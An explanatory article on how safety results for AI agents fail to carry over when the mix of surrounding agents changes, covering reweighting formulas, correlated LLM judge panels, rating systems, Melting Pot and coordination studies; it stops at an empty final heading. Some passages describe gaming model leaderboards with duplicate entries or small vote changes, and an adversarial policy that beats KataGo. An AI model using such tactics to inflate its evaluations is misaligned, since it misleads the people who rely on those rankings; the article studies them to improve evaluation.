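# When the mix of agents changes: distribution shift and safety in multi-agent AI systems

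## What is a mix of agents, and what can change about it?

An AI agent is a system that chooses its own actions over many steps to carry out a task. Examples include self-driving cars, trading programs, and language models that write and run code. Agents often share their surroundings with other agents. Developers test an agent among one set of agents and then release it among another. Researchers who study distribution shift in multi-agent systems examine whether a safety result from the test still holds after release.

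In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) give the example of a self-driving car manufacturer that may not know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival companies' vehicles, or will sell so well that they soon form the majority. The share may change from day to day, for example if a competitor recalls its product or a government outlaws human driving. Leibo and colleagues want the fleet to do well across many social situations, to deal sensibly with drivers it never met in training, and to produce good results if everyone drove the same way. The last aim matters to a company that hopes to grow, because a car that slips into the gaps other drivers leave may do no harm when such cars are 2 per cent of traffic, but there may be few gaps left when they are 90 per cent.

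A *type* is a class of agents that behave alike in the situations under consideration, such as one language model under one instruction, or one make of car running one version of its software. A *mix* is the share of each type in a population. It can be written as a vector x with one entry per type, where the entries sum to 1. If 70 per cent of the vehicles on a road have human drivers, 20 per cent come from maker A and 10 per cent from maker B, then x = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Treating all human drivers as one type is crude, because they vary in skill and sobriety. How finely to divide a population depends on which differences in behaviour are relevant to the harm in question.

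A *safety property* is a measurable condition on harm, for one agent or a whole system, such as at most two injury collisions per million kilometres. If h(x) is the rate of harm in mix x and c is the limit, the property holds when h(x) ≤ c. The *test mix* is the mix in which h was measured, and the *deployed mix* is the one in which people use the system.

Leibo and colleagues define a population in nearly the same way, as a probability distribution over policies, where a policy is the rule by which an agent picks actions given what it has observed so far. They fill each place in a simulation with an independent draw from that distribution. If a simulation has eight places and a type makes up 10 per cent of the population, the chance that the type is absent from a given run is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent, so a few runs give little evidence about how agents fare alongside that type.

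### Distribution shift, with and without other agents

In ordinary machine learning, *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. Sometimes the inputs come from a new source. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts from real applications, gives the example of a medical model trained on patients at a few hospitals and then used at others. Sometimes the same subgroups appear in different proportions, which researchers call *subpopulation shift*. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a change of weights. The training data follow the mixture Σ α_g P_g, where P_g is the distribution of examples within group g and α_g is that group's share. The data in use follow Σ β_g P_g, with the same groups but new shares β_g.

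A change in the proportions of the groups can, by itself, greatly lower a classifier's accuracy. Waterbirds, an image collection used by Yang and colleagues, has 4,795 training pictures, of which only 56 belong to the smallest group. A classifier that got those 56 wrong and the rest right would score 98.8 per cent. If that group made up half the pictures in use, the same classifier would score 50 per cent. Yang and colleagues also allow for groups with no training examples, which they consider harder to handle. *BREEDS* (2020) is a benchmark for that situation.

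The weights α and β are like the shares of each group in a test mix and a deployed mix of agents. In a population of agents, though, changing the shares can also change P_g, because agents may behave differently when the agents around them change. Drivers adjust to the traffic around them, for example, while a photograph of a duck stays the same whatever other photographs are in the dataset.

The reason is that other agents are part of each agent's environment. Suppose a car moves into the next lane. What happens then depends on the road, and also on whether the driver behind brakes. In the simplest formal version, the next state s′ depends on the current state s, the car's own action a, and the actions b of everybody else, with probability T(s′ | s, a, b). The car does not control b, so the odds it actually faces are

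P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b),

where π(b | s) is the probability that the others take actions b. The road and the laws of physics sit in T and the other drivers sit in π. Replace the drivers and P changes, although nobody has touched the road. Leibo and colleagues use this step to turn a game for N players into a smaller game for the *focal agents*, meaning the agents under test, with the *background population* around them absorbed into the rules. As they point out, a policy that works against one fixed set of co-players could become useless when the co-players change.

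Akbir's *Why multi-agent safety is important* illustrates the same idea with a playground. A child gets wet, either because it is raining or because a new kid has a water gun. The equation above treats both causes alike, as features of P, but the new kid, unlike the rain, might stop if asked. Other agents can respond to what the focal agent does, and their responses are a source of distribution shift that the hospital and bird examples lack. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) counts the actions and adaptations of other agents as a key source of shift. One of its examples is a negotiating agent that trains with partners whose tactics vary too little, and is then catastrophically overconfident when the stakes are high.

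### Five kinds of change

The share of each type can change while the types themselves stay the same. If maker B recalls all its cars, the mix goes from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to about (0.78, 0.22, 0). Every remaining vehicle follows the same rules as before, but the mix of vehicles around it is slightly different.

The mix can also gain a type of agent that had a share of zero in the test. A small experiment by Hammond and colleagues illustrates the kind of trouble this might cause. They gave two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model, further training on different driving conventions. One copy learned the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian practice of yielding to the left. A vision model described each road scene, and the two copies chose what to do. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the extra training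 failed in 2 of 40. Either convention works when every driver follows it, but a car that yields to the left is a hazard among cars that yield to the right. The extra training may also have made the models worse at driving in general, and separating that effect from the clash of conventions would require the failure rate of two drivers trained on the same convention.

Changes caused by updates are harder to notice. If maker A sends its cars new software overnight that leaves a shorter gap to the vehicle in front, the mix changes by the definition above, because cars that behave differently belong to different types. The old version's share drops to zero, and the new version takes over its 20 per cent. A count of vehicles by manufacturer would not show this change. Maker B's cars may now have more collisions, although nobody has altered them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task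 Solving* (2025) states more generally that a learning agent's expected return (the total reward it can expect to collect) may change when other agents update their policies, even if the environment and its own policy stay fixed. This is a formal observation and does not show how large the effect would be on a real road.

The vector x records only shares, so two populations can have the same x but differ in how many agents they contain or in who can reach whom. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured such an effect in a simulated financial market, where agents exchange messages over a network and trade for thirty days while a few harmful ones try to manipulate the rest. A run counted as a collapse if harmful information spread widely while prices went badly wrong or liquidity came under severe stress. The chance of collapse reached one half when 4.7 per cent of agents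 were harmful in a population of 100, but at 2.2 per cent in a population of 2,000. With 3 per cent harmful agents, the smaller population is therefore less likely than not to collapse and the larger one more likely than not, even though x is the same.

In that market, collapse also began at a lower share of harmful agents when Zhang and colleagues let information reach more of the network, but making agents more inclined to follow what they heard hardly changed the threshold. Enlarging the society while keeping the *number* of harmful agents fixed reduced the damage. These results depend on cut-offs for "collapse" that apply inside the simulator, and Zhang and colleagues do not offer them as thresholds for real markets.

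Finally, agents adapt to one another, even without new arrivals or a software release. Human drivers discover that maker A's cars always brake for someone who cuts in, so they start cutting in. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes how, when several agents learn at the same time, each one's environment keeps changing because the others are learning. A later survey, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), adds that these changes are harder to approximate than random noise because they come from the other agents' structured learning. In the driving example, people are reacting to the cars under test, so a trial among drivers who have never seen one cannot reveal the shift, however many kilometres it covers.

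These changes tend to happen together. A self-driving car that sells well takes share from other makes, may add to total traffic, and gives human drivers more practice at exploiting it. Most experiments vary one kind of change and hold the others constant, so it helps to distinguish the kinds when reading the results.

### Three things that can fail

The focal agent itself may behave worse. For example, a car that kept a steady distance among patient drivers starts braking hard and swerving among impatient ones.

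A system of agents may become more harmful even though each agent, inspected alone, looks as good as it did before. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) mentions an agent that is individually aligned (roughly, it does what its operators intend) but still takes part in an information cascade. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) examines a simpler case, in which four agents want a resource with room for two. If each agent tossed a coin to decide whether to ask for it, three or more would ask at once 31.25 per cent of the time. Groups of smaller language models overloaded the resource in 53.8 per cent of cases, and groups of larger ones in 72.5 per cent. The harm comes from the requests coinciding, although no single request is misconduct. The paper suggests that greater reasoning ability may make the agents' choices more alike. That explanation is shaky because the 43 runs varied several things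 at once, including the personalities given to the agents, so model size may not have caused the difference. The coin-toss comparison is still useful because it shows how to judge a group by its joint result without calling any member good or bad.

The harm done by the whole system includes harm that falls only on bystanders, which the focal agents' own scores leave out. To detect it, Leibo and colleagues propose measuring how the background population's rewards change when the focal agents arrive.

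A change in the mix can also change how agents rank. Suppose a regulator compares two cars and finds that car A has fewer collisions in the test mix, but car B has fewer in the deployed mix. The test has then picked the wrong car, even though both may stay under the legal limit in both mixes. The closest evidence in Leibo and colleagues' work is that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward were often less robust among unfamiliar agents than those trained to maximise their own reward. But this result is about rewards in games, and it doesn't show that the ranking reverses when the mix changes.

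The claim to be tested is that safe conduct in one mix does not imply safe conduct in another. In symbols, h(x) ≤ c in the test mix x does not guarantee h(x′) ≤ c in the deployed mix x′. One counterexample is enough to establish this. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that there are agents, each safe alone, that become unsafe in some pairings and stay safe in others. These agents were constructed for the proof, so the result shows that safety cannot be assumed to carry over from one mix to another, but not how often it does.

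Some test results hold for any mix of agents. A car with a mechanical limiter set to 50 km/h stays under 50 km/h in any traffic because its top speed doesn't depend on other drivers, although its collision rate does. The deployed mix can also be gentler than the test mix, and a car that passed among reckless drivers will probably pass among careful ones too. It might still fail, because a car set up for reckless traffic may brake so often that careful drivers run into the back of it.

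## When can results from one mix predict another?

A developer who has measured harm in one mix can sometimes calculate it for another without a new test. The easiest case is a large population in which agents meet in random pairs and every type's conduct is fixed. Let h_ij be the probability that an encounter goes wrong when type i meets type j. A random encounter brings those types together with probability x_i x_j, so the harm rate of the whole system is

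h(x) = Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j h_ij.

The sum runs over ordered pairs, so a meeting of two different types appears twice. The mix affects only the weights x_i x_j, so anyone who knows every h_ij can compute h(x′) for a new mix x′.

Take a marketplace in which software agents strike deals in pairs, and suppose that an encounter goes wrong if it ends in a dispute. Some agents are safe and the rest are risky. With invented dispute rates, the sum looks like this:

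| Encounter | Goes wrong | Share of encounters, 10% risky | Adds to harm rate | Share of encounters, 50% risky | Adds to harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe–safe | 1% | 81% | 0.81 points | 25% | 0.25 points |
| Safe–risky | 4% | 18% | 0.72 points | 50% | 2.00 points |
| Risky–risky | 30% | 1% | 0.30 points | 25% | 7.50 points |
| All | | 100% | 1.83% | 100% | 9.75% |

Risky–risky pairs cause 16 per cent of the harm in the first mix and 77 per cent in the second. A straight-line forecast would miss this increase. Harm is 1 per cent in a population with no risky agents and 1.83 per cent in one with 10 per cent risky agents. Extending a line through these two results predicts 5.15 per cent harm for an even split, about half the true figure.

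The statistical method of *importance weighting* gives the same result. Each recorded encounter between types i and j gets the weight x′_i x′_j / (x_i x_j), so that each pair of types counts in proportion to how often it would meet in the new mix. Here a risky–risky record counts 25 times and a safe–safe record about 0.31 times. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) applied such weights to *covariate shift*, where the inputs to a model become more or less frequent but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. In the marketplace, the pair of types is the input and the dispute is the outcome, so the method needs each h_ij to be the same in both mixes.

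The forecast also needs enough data on the pairs that will matter later. A test of 1,000 encounters at the first mix contains only about ten risky–risky pairs, of which about three should go wrong. If the failure rates for the other two kinds of pair are known, the forecast for the even split is 4.75 per cent when one of the ten goes wrong and 14.75 per cent when five do. Each of these forecasts is off by 5 points, and the chance of an error at least that large is about 30 per cent. Developers who can choose the pairings should therefore stage more of the rare ones. If each kind of pair gets a third of the 1,000 encounters, the standard error of the forecast falls from about 3.7 points to 0.8.

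### When the pair rates are missing or wrong

A type that was absent from the test has no measured pair rates, and calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero. Reweighting can then only give a range for the overall failure rate. Suppose a new type takes 10 per cent of the first marketplace, replacing safe and risky agents in proportion to their numbers. It takes part in 19 per cent of encounters. The other 81 per cent still go wrong at a rate of 1.83 per cent, which contributes 1.5 points, and the new type's encounters add between 0 and 19 points. The total is therefore between 1.5 and 20.5 per cent, too wide a range to base an approval on. A software update that changes an agent's behaviour causes the same problem.

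Agents can also react to one another. If an agent reacts only to the partner in front of it, the formula still works, because h_ij already includes the reaction. The trouble comes when agents react to the population at large. Suppose half of the safe agents take up risky tactics once they see that every second agent is getting away with them. The population is then 75 per cent risky in its conduct, and the harm rate is 18.4 per cent, almost twice the forecast. (Response curves, which a later section explains, describe how copying of this kind depends on numbers.)

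The formula also makes the strong assumption that agents meet at random. With equal numbers of safe and risky agents, the harm rate is 4 per cent if every safe agent deals with a risky one, and 15.5 per cent if agents deal only with their own type, even though x is the same in both cases. An operator who logs which types meet can correct the formula by replacing x_i x_j with the observed frequency of each pair. But the log describes the old mix, so the operator still has to predict how often each pair will meet in the new one.

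### Policies that alter their own population

The calculations above take the new mix as given, but releasing an agent may help to determine that mix. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the problem a general form. Their example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the applicant a high interest rate, and thereby makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once a model with parameters θ is in use. Its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about:

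PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ),

where Z is a case drawn from that distribution and ℓ is the loss on it. A test before release measures the loss on data that arose under some earlier model, which may be a very different number.

For a population of agents, D(θ) includes the mix of agents. Suppose a new, very patient trading agent makes risky tactics profitable, and the share of agents using them climbs from 10 to 50 per cent. A trial at 10 per cent will not reveal the problem, because the climb begins only after the release.

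Developers usually respond by retraining on fresh data. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the effect of retraining with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the coin then lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX, where ε is the strength of the feedback. If μ and ε are both 0.2, a model trained without feedback has θ = 0.2. Retraining moves θ to 0.24, then 0.248, and it settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. This model is *performatively stable*, meaning that retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. But the loss is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33, because a forecast further from ½ makes the coin itself more predictable.

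Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with no flat parts) and a small change in the model causes a sufficiently small change in the data. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) reviews extensions to several models that are retrained at the same time and to people who influence their neighbours in a network. Convergence again requires conditions on the loss or on the strength of the influence. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves, without limiting how strongly the model influences its target, that suitably regularised retraining (with a penalty that restrains the parameters) converges to the direction of a "stable signal", if a nonzero one exists.

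These theorems are about whether retraining settles, but a system can settle in a harmful state. For example, a trading agent may be perfectly fitted to a market that stays half risky. The theorems are also relevant to a harm only if the loss function includes it, and a trading agent's loss function may well omit harm to bystanders. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that deploying the same model twice gives the same distribution both times, but agents that remember the first deployment could break that assumption.

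### Harm that depends on a whole group

Many systems rely on groups larger than two, and their failure rates can rise very steeply with the share of bad members. Consider nine reviewers who vote on whether a piece of code is safe to run. A sound reviewer always votes correctly, a faulty one always votes wrongly, and each is faulty with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when at least five are faulty, which has probability

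Σ_{k=5}^{9} C(9,k) p^k (1 − p)^{9−k},

where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k reviewers from nine. At p = 10 per cent the result is 0.09 per cent, and at p = 30 per cent it is 9.9 per cent. Three times as many faulty reviewers produce about 110 times as many wrong decisions.

The new rate can still be calculated, because the voting rule is known and the reviewers do not influence one another. Testing whole panels would give much less warning. At the first mix, only about one panel in 1,100 reaches a wrong decision, so a trial of a few hundred panels would probably record no failures. It is better to use the same trial to measure how often individual reviewers err and calculate the panel's error rate from that, provided their errors are independent.

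For panels of language models, this is a poor assumption. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, for example whether one contradicts the other. He measured the average correlation φ between the errors of two judges and used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

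n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. Its majority was right on 72.0 per cent of items, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94 per cent. The best single judge scored 71.8 per cent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

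An answer counts as right in this experiment if it matches the majority of 100 human annotators. The annotators were divided on many items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. Kohli estimates that item difficulty explains only 6.8 per cent of the shortfall, or 13.5 per cent when he divides the items more finely by difficulty. The shortfall was smaller, at 7.6 points, on a task with two possible answers.

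Correlated errors change the shape of the forecast as well as its level. If the nine reviewers are copies of one model and always fail together, the panel is wrong 10 per cent of the time at p = 10 per cent and 30 per cent at p = 30 per cent. The steep curve becomes a straight line, and the extra eight reviewers do not reduce errors. To predict a panel's performance, a developer therefore needs to know how many of its members share a model, as well as how often each one errs.

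### Ratings depend on who else is playing

Changing the mix can reverse which of two agents ranks higher, even when every pairwise win rate stays the same. Suppose an agent beats type P 70 per cent of the time and loses to type Q 70 per cent of the time. Against a population that is 80 per cent P and 20 per cent Q, it wins 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 per cent of its games. If the shares swap, it wins 38 per cent. A rival that wins half its games against each type ranks below it in the first population and above it in the second.

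Elo, the rating system used in chess, reduces match results to one number per player and predicts each game from the difference between two ratings. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where this fails. Among three Go programs, a version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network 70 per cent of the time. The policy-network version beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the value-network version 60 per cent of the time. A single number per player cannot represent such a cycle. Elo ratings fitted to these and five other programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three match-ups.

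An agent's Elo rating also rises if somebody enters more copies of an opponent that it beats. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with three agents, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99 per cent of the time. All three have an average result of 0 in log-odds. Adding a second copy of C raises B's average to 1.15 and lowers A's to −1.15, although none of the agents has changed.

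Their remedy, *Nash averaging*, scores agents against a calculated mix instead of the agents that happened to enter. The mix comes from a game in which two players each choose a probability distribution over the agents. Each player's payoff is the expected log-odds that an agent drawn from their distribution beats one drawn from the other player's. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a mix that no other mix can beat on average. There may be several, so the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly, and each agent's rating is its average result against that mix. For A, B and C, the equilibrium gives each a third. After the duplication, it gives a third each to A and B and a sixth to each copy of C, and all the ratings stay at zero.

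The ratings still depend on which types entered, even though the number of copies no longer matters. A tiny change in the results can also make a rating jump, from 0 to −1.5 in another three-agent example from the same paper. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that when the method rates agents on tasks, the equilibrium may rest on just a few tasks even with plenty of data, and users cannot give important tasks more weight.

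Duplicates have since become a practical concern for public leaderboards, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in data from one such site, including or excluding a single family of models could move other models by up to four places, and adding copies of an unrelated model could move one by as many as 15. Removing the same number of votes at random would account for some of the smaller shifts. Noise in the votes is a separate problem. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports that well-chosen changes to fewer than 1 per cent of the matches can change which model ranks first.

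Newer ratings extend Nash averaging beyond two-player contests. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) treat an evaluation as a game in which two players choose models and a third chooses prompts that separate them. They rated 17 models on 500 prompts, then added redundant prompts on which the leading model did badly. After 250 of these, the leader had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it still ranked first in their equilibrium ratings after 500. The method guarantees that exact duplicates won't change the ratings, but near-duplicates can still shift them somewhat. It also needs a result for every pair of models on every prompt, which is expensive. Liu and colleagues used the leading model as the judge, so they warn against treating the ranking as objective.

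In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) present a rating method whose results do not change when copies of an agent are added. They describe it as the first such method for games with any number of players and any mix of shared and opposed interests. Strong agents often tie under this method. On a set of 18 language-model tasks, four models with different strengths tied for first place. The tie seems to describe the data fairly, but it is little help to a buyer who needs one model for one job.

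Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that a maker can also gain from copies of its model through chance, even when all voters share the same preferences and the rating model is correct. Each copy receives its own random sample of votes, so more copies give the maker more chances of a lucky score. Their proposed system asks each maker to rank its own models. When the votes contradict that ranking, the system gives all the models involved the lowest of their scores. The most a maker can then gain from copies shrinks in proportion to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair of models. The proof assumes that all voters have the same preferences, but real users' preferences differ.

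Resistance to duplicates is useful when the number of copies depends only on who happened to enter. It can be unsuitable for forecasting harm, because a type that makes up 80 per cent of a deployed population will turn up in most encounters. Nash averaging replaces the deployed mix with one that is hard to beat, which is closer to the worst-case training covered in a later section. A buyer who knows roughly which agents its own agent will meet would do better with the full table of pairwise results, which it can reweight to match that mix.

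## How do agents fare with partners they never trained with?

A full table of pairwise results requires testing with every type of agent, but a developer cannot test with agents that rivals have not yet built. Instead, developers usually keep some partners out of training and use them only for testing. Melting Pot, the test suite by Leibo and colleagues, does this in a fixed order.

The test begins with a *substrate*, a simulated environment with its own map, objects and rules. Developers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like. The test's designers separately train a background population, which the agents being tested, called focal agents, never meet during training. The substrate and the background population together make a test *scenario*. During the scenario, the focal agents' policies stay fixed, although the agents can still react to what they see. The score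 is the average reward per focal agent. Because the substrate is the same as in training, a drop in the score suggests that the unfamiliar partners are the cause.

To make a background agent, the designers decide how it should behave, reward it during training for the events that produce this behaviour, and then watch it for 10 to 30 runs. In a game about a polluted river, for example, they built an agent that cleans only while others are cleaning.

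Most scenarios have one of three modes. In *resident* mode, focal agents are the majority and a few strangers join them. In *visitor* mode, the focal agents are the minority. In *universalization* mode, copies of one focal agent fill every place. The car manufacturer in the first section would need all three modes, because its cars start as visitors and might eventually make up all the traffic.

### The 2021 results

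Leibo and colleagues ran three learning algorithms on 21 substrates with about 85 scenarios. For each substrate they trained a group of agents together for a billion steps. They also trained versions that maximised the group's average reward instead of their own, except in zero-sum games.

In the game Pure Coordination, agents scored much lower when they joined a group of strangers than when one stranger joined theirs. Players collect one of three resources, and two players who meet earn a reward only if their resources match. Agents trained with an algorithm called OPRE earned 4.5 on average within their training group. When seven of them hosted one stranger who was set on a single resource, they earned 4.1. When one of them visited seven strangers who all preferred the same resource, it earned between 0.9 and 1.1, depending on the resource. Agents that had trained among those strangers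 earned 3.2 to 3.7, so a better score was possible.

In two other games, the company decided whether own-reward or group-reward training looked better. In Stag Hunt, two players who both bring "stag" earn the most, but a player who brings stag to someone with "hare" does badly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting, although two co-operators earn more than two defectors. These are the average rewards of the OPRE agents:

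| Game | Company | Trained for own reward | Trained for group reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Training group | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| Stag Hunt | One visitor among seven hare players | 26.4 | 2.4 |
| Stag Hunt | One visitor among seven stag players | 34.1 | 16.4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Training group | 7.1 | 22.8 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Six residents with two defectors | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | One visitor among seven co-operators | 28.2 | 5.5 |

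The group-reward agents did better with their training companions and worse in every other row. The rankings therefore reverse in these games, although the overall result did not establish a reversal. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had only learned to co-operate, which left them open to exploitation by defectors. This fits the results with the hare players and the two defectors, but it can't explain the poor score among stag players, who were co-operating. Another possibility is the "lazy agent" problem, in which an agent that shares in everyone's reward has less reason to earn its own and learns to do less, which lowers its score once the sharing stops.

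A high score also doesn't guarantee safe conduct. The own-reward visitor earned 28.2 among co-operators largely by taking advantage of them. Leibo and colleagues found that the background population earned higher rewards on average alongside group-reward agents. A regulator worried about harm to bystanders might therefore prefer group-reward agents, even though they scored worse.

Group reward helped in Clean Up, a game where every agent wants to pick berries but some agent has to clean the river. When trained with the V-MPO algorithm, agents rewarded for their own results earned nothing in their training group, while agents rewarded for the group's results earned 188.6. The agents trained on group reward also earned more with partners they had never trained with.

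The universalization mode, which fills every place with copies of one agent, exposed a different weakness. In a game called Metabolic Cycles, which requires players to keep two chemical processes running, OPRE agents earned 237.9 in their training group and between 139 and 178 with strangers. With copies of themselves, their average fell to 1.5. The agents had divided the work among themselves, so a team of identical specialists left part of it undone.

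In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles. They warn that without such tests, researchers can mistake agents getting used to one another for real progress.

### Why agents develop private conventions

In *self-play*, an agent trains with copies of itself. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a small game to show how this can fail with a new partner. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point, or 0.9 if it is one particular lever. If they choose different levers, they score nothing. An agent trained in self-play settles on one of the nine levers worth a full point and scores 1.0 with its copies every time, but the choice among those nine is an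 accident of training. A second agent, trained separately in the same way, will probably have settled on a different lever, in which case the two score nothing together.

In symbols, self-play looks for the policy that maximises J(π¹, π²), the expected score when both players' policies come from the same training run. *Other-Play*, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, maximises

E_{φ∼Φ} J(π¹, φ(π²)),

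where Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged and φ is drawn from it at random. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine full-point levers. An agent that picks one of them will match its shuffled partner one time in nine, for an expected score of 0.11. The 0.9 lever stays where it is under every shuffle, so Other-Play agents choose it and score 0.9 with each other, even when they trained separately. Self-play would never choose this lever, since it looks inferior to an agent that is sure of its partner.

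Hu and colleagues also tried Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. Their agents scored higher than self-play agents when paired with partners from separate training runs. Hu and colleagues also report higher scores with human players, but describe that result as preliminary.

The method requires the designer to know the game's symmetries and the partner to have trained in a compatible way. Hu and colleagues accordingly define *zero-shot coordination* as a problem in which designers may agree beforehand on a training method but not on a strategy, and their agents must work together at the first attempt. In *ad hoc teamwork*, an agent, such as a robot footballer, joins an existing team whose members may have come from anywhere, and learns about them as it plays. Rival manufacturers that have agreed on nothing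 face a problem closer to ad hoc teamwork.

Researchers usually test zero-shot coordination by pairing agents trained in separate runs of the same code with different random seeds, but agents from different companies are unlikely to share code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how well zero-shot coordination methods hold up when implementation details differ.

### Cooking with strangers

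Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied private conventions in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it, and both receive the same reward. The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in populations of three. They also recorded 12 to 17 games between people in each of five kitchens, and randomly split the recordings into two groups. They built a model of human play from the first group and used it to train a third kind of agent. They then built another model from the second group and paired every agent with it as a stand-in for a human.

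Agents trained only with other agents did very well when paired with each other. When paired with a stand-in for a human partner, they struggled to match even a simple imitation of human play. The agent trained with a human model did much better, even though that model was crude.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one kind of agent. The agent trained with a human model earned more than the alternatives in three kitchens and about as much as the best of them in the other two. These results exclude 41 games, including many in which people seemed more interested in obstructing the agent than in cooking. With those games included, its advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), but its advantage over the agents trained in populations remained significant.

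The recorded games suggest what the conventions were. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot, and when a person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents relied on everybody moving in the same direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. People often worked out these habits and adapted to them, which may be why the difference was smaller with real people than with the stand-in. If so, part of an agent's good result comes from its partner's adapting and could disappear with a less patient partner.

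Recordings of people are expensive to collect. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested whether a varied set of artificial partners could replace them. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, starts with 32 agents, each trained by self-play from a different random starting point. The researchers save three versions of each agent: untrained, partly trained (at half its final score) and fully trained. They freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to do well with all of them. The partners vary in their conventions because they began from different starting points, and in skill because they were saved at different stages of training.

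The weaker partners in the training pool were essential. An agent trained with the whole pool made 10.6 deliveries per game with a stand-in for human players, compared with 4.7 for an agent trained only with fully trained partners. With partners that acted at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Also varying the design of the partners' neural networks did not improve results further. In a study with 114 people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent outscored agents from the other methods, including one trained with a model of human play, and participants preferred it.

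The randomly acting partners in that test were new individuals, but the training pool already contained others like them. The score of 8.6 therefore measures how well the agent handles new members of a familiar type. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example with an unfamiliar type. A person wants to make tomato soup in a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, but the Fictitious Co-Play agent adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. Every partner in the agent's training pool had trained to maximise the game's score, at various levels of skill, and none avoided onions out of personal preference.

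### Are opponents safer than partners?

Carroll and colleagues argued that unfamiliar players should cause less trouble in competitive games than in cooperative ones. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent can plan for its opponent's best reply, and any worse reply can only help it. In their competitive example, an agent expects 3 points but gets 7 because its human opponent makes a mistake. In their example with shared rewards, an agent expects 8 points but gets 1 because it relied on the human to choose well.

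The guarantee holds for an agent that has found the best play. A program trained by self-play only approximates the best play, and it practices mostly in positions that its own style leads to. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. The opponent won nearly all of its games against KataGo but lost easily to human amateurs. The three players form a cycle, like the Go programs in the previous section.

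*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested two kinds of additional training and a different network design as defences against such attacks. Some stopped the known attacks, but none stopped an attacker newly trained against the defended program.

KataGo's record against ordinary opponents did not reveal this weakness, because it included almost no opponents of the new type. The case is extreme, since the attacker could practise against a copy of its target. The result shows that a type able to defeat a very strong agent can exist, but not how often an agent would meet one by chance.

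### Language-model agents

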